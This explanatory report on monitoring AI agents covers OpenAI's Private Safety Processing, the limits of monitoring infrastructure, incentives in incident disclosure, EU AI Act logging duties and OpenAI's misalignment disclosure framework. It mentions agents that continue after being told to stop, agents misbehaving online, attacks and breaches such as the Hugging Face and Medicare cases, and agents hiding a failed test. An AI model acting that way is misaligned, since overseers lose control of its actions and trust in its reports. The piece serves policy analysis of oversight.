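OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing mainly to catch misuse by people, but the company also mentions agents that continue after someone has told them to stop. It announced the system in August 2026 and has since added it to the data options for API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans.

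OpenAI makes exceptions to this privacy protection. It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review and reporting. It may also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice. It can then either keep encrypted records that staff can't read unless the law requires it, or let staff read content that its classifiers have flagged, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks.

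OpenAI's announcement includes no measurements of the system's accuracy. Restricted access also makes accuracy harder to measure, because staff who can't read flagged text can't tell a false alarm from a real case unless the customer shares the evidence. A customer that has misused the model has little reason to share it. OpenAI could measure accuracy better by asking volunteers to place constructed transcripts, some harmful and some harmless, in their own storage. It would then know which transcripts should be flagged without seeing anyone's real data.

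Developers can also limit exposure by summarising many conversations together. OpenAI has had AI models review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, look for misaligned behaviour that might explain the change, and group the results into common themes. The company used only conversations from users whose settings allow their data to improve its models. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as usual to contain breaches of the company's rules for model behaviour. A worsening mood therefore helps to direct a search but is weak evidence about any one conversation. If the usual rate were one in 1,000, a reviewer would still have to read about 500 of the selected conversations to find each breach. The method is also of little use for monitoring unattended agents, because there is no user present whose mood could worsen.

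### Whether the infrastructure exists

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that companies don't yet have. Madhulika Srikumar leads the AI safety programme at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Vinh Nguyen is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. They say monitoring tools exist, but none is mature enough for the number and complexity of agents now in use.

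Srikumar and Nguyen's main example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, tool call and reasoning step would be too expensive, and the records would be held by several companies that don't share them. Automated monitors add computing costs, and someone who knows banking still has to decide whether a flagged decision was discriminatory or a defensible judgement. They point to cybersecurity, where 71 percent of professionals in monitoring centres report burnout and many alerts are false. They also cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

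The need for monitoring is growing as more agents take actions, such as editing files or making payments, instead of only looking up information. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, tools that take actions rose from 27 percent of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026.

Some evidence counts against Srikumar and Nguyen. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists 14 commercial monitoring products and services from companies such as Datadog, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI's system for API customers also provides part of what Srikumar and Nguyen want. Their argument about computing costs is weaker than it appears, since they report that Anthropic cut the overhead of its misuse classifiers from 23 percent to about 1 percent by first screening everything with a method that uses little compute.

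But RAND's list of products gives no recall figures, so it doesn't show that any of them reliably catches an agent's misbehaviour. The bank's records would also still be scattered. Srikumar and Nguyen are therefore probably right that mature infrastructure is lacking, though cost seems a smaller obstacle than divided evidence and the shortage of qualified reviewers.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents most closely and agree on a common format for records, with privacy rules built in. This is sensible as long as low-risk agents still get some random checks, since their access may grow. To the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them, they reply that sandboxes and limited permissions matter, but argue that these are enough on their own only if a company can predict every failure.

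### What customers and regulators can't see

Customers and regulators have a hidden-action problem with the developer, similar to the one the developer has with its agents. They usually can't see how much of its traffic the developer monitors, how many alerts it dismisses or what its monitors miss. Customers know some things the developer doesn't, such as what they authorised and what happened in their own systems. Regulators normally start without the developer's records or the customers'.

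Customers who chose a developer by its number of published incidents would reward weak monitoring. Suppose one developer's agents commit 100 violations and it finds 80, while another's commit 200 and it finds 20. If both publish everything they find, the second looks four times as safe, although its agents commit twice as many violations. A developer can also find violations and not disclose them. NDTV reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

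Outside reviews can narrow this gap, as can legal duties to keep records and report incidents. A developer has more reason to report an incident if staying silent would leave it worse off, just as offenders have more reason to come forward when doing so lowers their penalty.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The main logging and monitoring duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include agents that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but not normally agents that write code or book flights. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these logging and monitoring duties.

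| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system to record events automatically | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitor the system in use | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days | Provider | 2 December 2027 in practice |
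| Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

The high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the 2027 rules will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after the deadline, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The incident-reporting entry needs a qualification, because a legal briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ties the new dates to the chapter of the Act that contains the logging rules, and incident reporting is in another chapter. But incident reporting concerns the same high-risk systems, so it should have little effect before those dates.

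A serious incident broadly means death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of essential infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Inventing a company's earnings or hiding a failed test would usually not qualify. Under the law, regulators will therefore learn about some of the worst results of agents' misbehaviour, but little about how often agents exceed their authority.

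The amended Act makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office will receive those providers' serious-incident reports and can demand information and carry out inspections. According to an unofficial guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the office can impose payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. The travel company's agent runs on someone else's model, so if it were high-risk, national authorities would normally supervise it. Those authorities might then receive the travel company's report but not the developer's alerts about the same agent.

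### OpenAI's voluntary disclosures

Where no such legal duty applies, developers largely decide what to publish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that, after more accounts of its agents misbehaving online, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define when to share misalignment incidents. The company adopted its disclosure framework on 16 September 2026. Until then, ITPro reports, it had often waited to collect several cases or put them in a new model's system card.

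Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case for publication, but senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. A published report describes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. The company can publish before fixing the problem, which should help other developers look for the same fault sooner.

The framework is weakest for the incidents that most affect outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone to the track for large investigations, the only one without a deadline. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably have gone there too. OpenAI notified the Australian agency 29 days after documenting that breach, and the published targets wouldn't have required it to act faster. A separate deadline for warning victims would fix this without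 requiring OpenAI to publish an unfinished investigation.

OpenAI describes the framework as a first step towards an industry standard. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. OpenAI's first six reports did not cover every known case, and the company warned readers not to use them to judge how common misalignment is. To let readers judge that, OpenAI would also have to publish how many cases employees flagged, how many it investigated and kept private, and what share of its agents' work the monitors had covered.
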